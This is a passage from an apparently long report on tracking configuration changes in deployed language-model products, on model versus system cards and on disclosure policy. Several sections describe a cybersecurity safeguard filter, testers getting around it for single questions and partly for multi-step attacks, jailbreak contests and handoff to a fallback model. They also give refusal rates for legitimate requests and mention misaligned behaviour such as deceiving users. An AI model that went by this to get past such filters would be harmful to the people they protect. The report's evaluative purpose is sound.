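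Other recent work tries to reduce the resources needed for testing or make it more routine. *CASPER* (2026) develops a way to choose which groups of tests to run first after an update. In one of its cases, a real revision of a coding agent's instructions for submitting finished work did not improve the agent's results. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) examines edits that look like general improvements but make a particular task worse. Its minimum set of checks includes fixed examples, recorded prompt and model versions, automated tests and a sample that people rate.

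*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies building on a hosted model should block each update until it passes their own tests. They can do this when moving from one dated version to another, but not when the host changes something behind the same identifier, because they then have no update to block.

A prompt can become outdated with no edit to test, because the dates, web addresses or models it refers to may no longer be current. *Configuration, Not Conscience* counted 15 different model identifiers in a collected copy of the prompt for Claude Cowork.

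### Which change was responsible?

Suppose a product has an old and a new version of each of five parts: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the default effort, the routing rule and the classifier threshold. One model name can then refer to 2⁵ = 32 configurations.

Let x_i be 1 for users who have the new version of part i and 0 for everyone else, and let e_i be the effect of that new version on the success rate. If the effects simply add up, the average success rate for a group of users is

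S = b + e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + e₃x₃ + e₄x₄ + e₅x₅

where b is the rate with all five old versions. Now suppose the new prompt (part 1) and the new effort default (part 2) always reach the same users. Then x₁ = x₂ for everyone, and the data depend only on the sum e₁ + e₂. If the success rate falls from 80% to 74%, each row below fits equally well:

| Effect of the new prompt | Effect of the new default | Success rate with both | Success rate with the new prompt only |
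|---|---|---|---|
| −6 points | 0 | 74% | 74% |
| −3 points | −3 points | 74% | 77% |
| +2 points | −8 points | 74% | 82% |

A million more conversations would measure the six-point fall more precisely but would not show how much the new prompt and the new default each contributed to it. Only the last column distinguishes the three explanations, and nobody in the usage data has the new prompt without the new default. If the third row is correct, the company could make the product worse by removing the new prompt.

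The company can solve this by assigning the new version of each part at random, independently of the others. With 32,000 conversations, each of the 32 configurations gets about 1,000. To estimate the effect of the new prompt, the company compares the 16,000 conversations that have it with the 16,000 that don't. At a success rate near 80%, the standard error of that difference is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points when comparing two single configurations. Comparing single configurations still matters if the effects don't simply add up, for example if lower effort does more harm under a prompt that also asks for short answers.

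Users can't run this experiment because they don't know which versions they have. Even Anthropic, which could inspect and alter every part of Claude Code, needed about six weeks to explain the complaints.

### What a full record would contain

For each change to a part of the configuration, a sufficient record would hold a hash of the new version, the dates when it was in force, the group of users affected, the reason for the change and the tests the company ran. Anthropic published most of this information about Claude Code's word limit, but only after removing it. The entry would have been short:

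| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and hash | System prompt, with a code computed from the new text |
| Dates | April 16 to April 20, 2026 |
| Users affected | Claude Code users on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 |
| Reason | Opus 4.7 writes at length and uses more tokens |
| Tests | Several weeks of internal tests without a regression; 3% lower in a later evaluation |

Each answer would also need an ID for the configuration that produced it. A programmer who got poor work on April 17 could then have looked up the ID and seen that the system prompt had changed the day before. Text specific to one user, such as memory, could go in a copy of the record that only that user can open.

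Parts of such a record already exist. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester who noted the hash can return to the same version later. They propose that companies log, within a fixed period, every change to prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tool access, computing budgets and the software that splits text into tokens. Paixão and colleagues recommend that researchers who use coding agents report the exact agent release, the model's settings and the enabled features, and save the captured instructions where possible.

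### Objections to full records

Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Computing a hash costs almost nothing, so most of the expense would come from testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that DailyBench, an independent project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A large company could easily afford that, though it would need a much bigger test to detect a drop of a few points. Leaving the testing to outsiders is less realistic, since six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

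Secrecy is a weaker objection, because hashes would keep the text hidden, as they would for redacted prompts. But a hash alone would not hide a short setting, such as a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00. With two decimal places, the threshold has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the setting before hashing it. Competitors may still get a hint of a coming launch from the timing of entries.

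The security objection is stronger for filters. If a company discloses that it has loosened its biology classifier, attackers learn when to try again. The company could delay those entries or at first show them only to outside auditors, but users whose harmless requests were blocked would then wait longer for an explanation. The security objection does not justify withholding entries about reasoning effort or word limits.

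A complete log would also be too long to read. The coding agent OpenCode had 930 releases in about 14 months, or about two a day. Most users would need only the entry that applies to the answer they're reading, and software could find it from the configuration code. Someone who wants an overview could start with the largest edits, since five to ten releases account for half of the changed text in each agent. But this would put a one-line word limit near the bottom of the list, even if it changed answers a lot. It would be better to rank entries by how much they changed the answers to a fixed set of prompts, if someone regularly replaces the prompts so that companies can't tune their products to them.

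## Documenting a model and documenting a system

Besides version records, companies publish longer documents when they launch a model. These may describe the model, meaning the weights, or the system, meaning the whole configuration people use. How much they help someone trace a change in behavior depends on which they describe. A document about the weights can stay accurate for as long as the company offers those weights, but one about the system may be out of date after the next prompt edit.

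### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers would publish with each trained model to describe its intended uses and test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper among the standards for disclosing basic facts about a model, such as its size and architecture. Six of the 13 companies scored in the index (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) met none of the four criteria for information about the model itself.

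Launch documents have come to cover more of the product layer, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic called theirs system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes the router. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The filter uses both verdicts to determine whether to block. The card also explains what happens to a flagged request in the apps and in the API.

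Neumann and colleagues write that model and system cards usually don't report system prompts. Anthropic publishes its apps' core prompts elsewhere, but the Fable 5 card describes one edit to them. Before launch, the company told Fable 5 not to give specific guidance on doses and combinations of illegal drugs, even if the user presented the request as harm reduction. The model could still give information that might save a life in the moment.

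### One model with two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why the distinction between documenting a model and documenting a system matters. Anthropic calls them "two configurations of a new large language model". They have the same weights but different safeguards, and one card of more than 300 pages covers both. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 when it wanted to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable 5 when it wanted to learn what the public would get, though some of the results describe neither configuration.

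| Result in the card | What the testers used | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' tests of help with biological and chemical weapons | An earlier version without the training to refuse harmful requests | Closely related weights |
| Cybersecurity skill | Mythos 5 through the API, safeguards off | The model |
| Answers to harmful requests in Claude's app | Fable 5 with its classifiers and a near-final app prompt | The app in early June 2026 |
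| Public contest to break the cybersecurity filter | Opus 4.8 with a similar filter | A different system |

The gap between model and system is widest in cybersecurity. In a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5, reasoning that the classifiers fired so consistently that it must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to. This is plausible, but on a similar benchmark, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. If Opus 4.8 takes over work that the stronger model has already begun, it might get further than it would from the start.

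In the launch post, Anthropic argues that Fable 5 will show about as much misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users, as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. The card is more precise and treats Fable 5's behavior as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. The difference hardly matters here because those two models scored about the same on Anthropic's tests of misaligned behavior. If the substitute model, Opus 4.8, had behaved worse, the launch post's argument would have failed.

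Some fixes change an app without changing the underlying model. Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that it largely fixed the problem in its chat app, claude.ai, by editing the system prompt, and that it is still working on a fix in training.

### What the system prompt changed

Anthropic ran the same test for harmful requests with and without the app's system prompt. It sent requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas, from violent extremism to surveillance, and counted the answers that did not help with the harm. It also sent a second set of sensitive but legitimate requests and counted the refusals.

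| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests: API, no system prompt | Same, claude.ai | Legitimate requests refused: API, no system prompt | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by 0.15 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 0.2 points on each figure. The extra classifiers made no measurable difference on this test, probably because they cover only a few of the 16 areas. The app's prompt had a larger effect, reducing the number of harmful requests Fable 5 would mishandle from about 306 to 149 in 10,000. It also increased refusals of legitimate requests from about one to 49 in 10,000.

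The system prompt also changes how the models rank on safety. Among the three models available in the app, Sonnet 4.6 gave the highest share of safe answers without a system prompt and the lowest with one. The differences are small, however, and the results are not fully comparable, because Anthropic tested Fable 5 only with extended reasoning but averaged Sonnet's and Opus's results over runs with and without it.

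A bank that runs its assistant on Fable 5 writes its own system prompt, so neither column describes that assistant. The API column is the better starting point, but the bank would need to repeat the test with its own prompt.

### Why evaluators must report the configuration

A correct test result can still mislead if the report doesn't say which configuration was tested. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5, which completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in six of ten attempts. The institute also tested the filter that Anthropic planned to put on Fable 5. Its testers got around the filter for single questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

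Someone who knew only the first result might think that any Fable 5 customer could attack a company network, while someone who knew only the second might conclude that the model lacked the skill. Both results are useful because the institute stated what it had tested.

Anthropic's public contest for breaking its cybersecurity filter drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Those attempts targeted Opus 4.8, with a classifier similar to Fable 5's and a different probe. Anthropic acknowledges that the two setups are not identical, so the public contest is indirect evidence about Fable 5. Only about 2,000 attempts, in a private contest, targeted Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded.

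Labels can also be wrong. On June 11, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card, all about coding or office automation. The mistake probably misled few readers, because the classifiers rarely fire on such tasks and the two configurations should score about the same. The same mistake on the cybersecurity figures would have attributed a restricted product's abilities to a public one.

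Wang and colleagues' advice to report how a test accessed the model is therefore incomplete. An evaluator should also report the model identifier, the date, the system prompt used, which classifiers were on, how the test counted flagged requests, and the reasoning effort. One of the June 11 corrections was to the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on a simulated business task.

### Does a card change when the product does?

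A company can update a card quickly. Anthropic first revised the card the day after it abandoned Fable 5's hidden safeguard, and it listed the edits in a changelog.

The other known revision, from June 25, mostly corrected errors. Neither revision could cover Anthropic's replacement of the biology classifier in August. The card also states that flagged requests go to "the most recent Claude Opus model". That was true in June, but not after Opus 5 came out, when cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

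In the June card's section on harmful requests, Anthropic warned that prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from models, and called the Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June. A new model gives the company an occasion to publish new results. On September 1, Anthropic published a card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards. The August classifier came out between the two cards, so for several weeks the June card no longer fully described the Fable 5 that people were using.

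### What official texts ask for

Neumann and colleagues searched for policy documents that mention system-level instructions and found eight. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. For advanced models that pose systemic risks, it calls for a "model specification" covering the principles a model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. Evaluators are supposed to receive this specification.

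According to Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Code, it encourages companies to consider publishing what they document but does not require them to. A company can therefore sign the Code and still keep its prompts secret.

The Code does not require a change log or a new evaluation when a prompt changes. Neumann and colleagues also find that it does not require version numbers or cover layered prompts, such as a bank's instructions added to the model provider's.

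In the United States, Executive Order 14319, also from July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors may show neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order forbids developers to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A slanted instruction might therefore be allowed if the vendor publishes it, depending on whether a page that few users visit counts as accessible.

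The White House budget office turned the order into guidance in December 2025. Agencies should obtain at least model, system or data cards, and they may ask for more. The guidance mentions system prompts under training, a company's own controls and changes by third parties, so it allows for instructions from several parties, but it doesn't mention them under evaluations. Neumann and colleagues infer that the budget office assumed reading a prompt was enough. That may be too strong, since agencies can request evaluations separately and the guidance covers tests for bias in a model's output. But the guidance doesn't link a given prompt to a test of its effects. Because cards usually omit the prompt, an agency that asks only for the minimum will probably not see it.

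Guidance for public bodies that use AI themselves comes closer to what a version record needs. The UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, tells public-sector teams to document their models, data sets and system prompts, and to make sure operators understand how the system works in different situations. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency goes further in its trial of language models for assessing procurement applications. It plans to put models, prompts and data sets under change control so it can show how it assessed each group of applicants. A draft guide from Singapore proposes testing how system prompts affect behavior, for example whether an application reveals data or filters too much.

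The Australian agency has a practical reason to record changes to its prompt. If it edited the prompt halfway through a round of applications, it would judge some applicants by different instructions, and a rejected company could object. Companies that sell chatbots rarely have to justify individual answers in this way.

### What the Transparency Index scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has appeared since 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of the 2025 indicators bear directly on records of changes:

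| Indicator | Result for the 13 companies |
|---|---|
| A public change log for the model | All 13 have one |
| A published protocol for versioning and retiring the model | Seven have one; Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI do not |
| The default system prompt for at least one distribution channel | AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM disclose one; Mistral does not; unclear for the rest |

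Wan and colleagues give only a combined score for the last indicator and three others on model behavior. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM met all four, so they met the last one, and Mistral met none. The other nine companies met some of the four, but the combined score doesn't show whether the last indicator was among them.

The perfect result for change logs shows only that the logs exist. Abraham and Bucknall found that few companies' logs describe changes in an existing model's behavior. Anthropic can meet the prompt indicator with its chat app's prompt, although it doesn't publish the one for Claude Code. None of the three indicators requires a record of changes to classifiers, routing or default settings. A company could meet all three and still make every kind of unannounced change described in the earlier sections.

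Scores in the index are also hard to compare from year to year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a mean score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the year before, partly because some companies disclosed less and partly because the test changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%.

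### Tracking the model or the system

Tracking the model has the advantage of stability. As long as θ stays the same, a result from June can be compared with one from December. Results for different models, such as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, can also be compared. Model-level tests are also the right basis for judging the worst case. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state actor that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Fable 5's classifiers would not protect against misuse of a stolen copy.

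But nobody can test a model's weights in isolation. A tester has to choose a chat template, a reasoning effort and often a harness, and any of these can change the score, as the harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A model's score is therefore its score in some reference configuration, and is comparable only if the tester publishes that configuration and keeps it the same.

System-level tests measure what people get, including failures that exist only in the product layer. No test of the weights alone would have found the bug that discarded Claude Code's reasoning. But there are many systems to test, and each result soon goes out of date. Fable 5 alone runs in a chat app, in coding tools and in the products of every developer who writes a prompt for it, and some verified customers have different filters.

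Which kind of evidence should come first depends on the decision. A government worried about weapons needs to know what the model can do with its safeguards off. A school choosing a tutoring app or a federal agency buying an assistant needs tests of that product, so a model card alone is a poor minimum requirement for procurement.

Companies can document both the model and the system by running the full set of evaluations on each new set of weights and a smaller, fixed set on their main products after each significant edit. Anthropic's test of harmful requests already has separate columns for claude.ai and the API. The company could rerun the claude.ai column whenever it changes the prompt and publish the new figure with its date, leaving the API column alone while the weights and filters stay the same.
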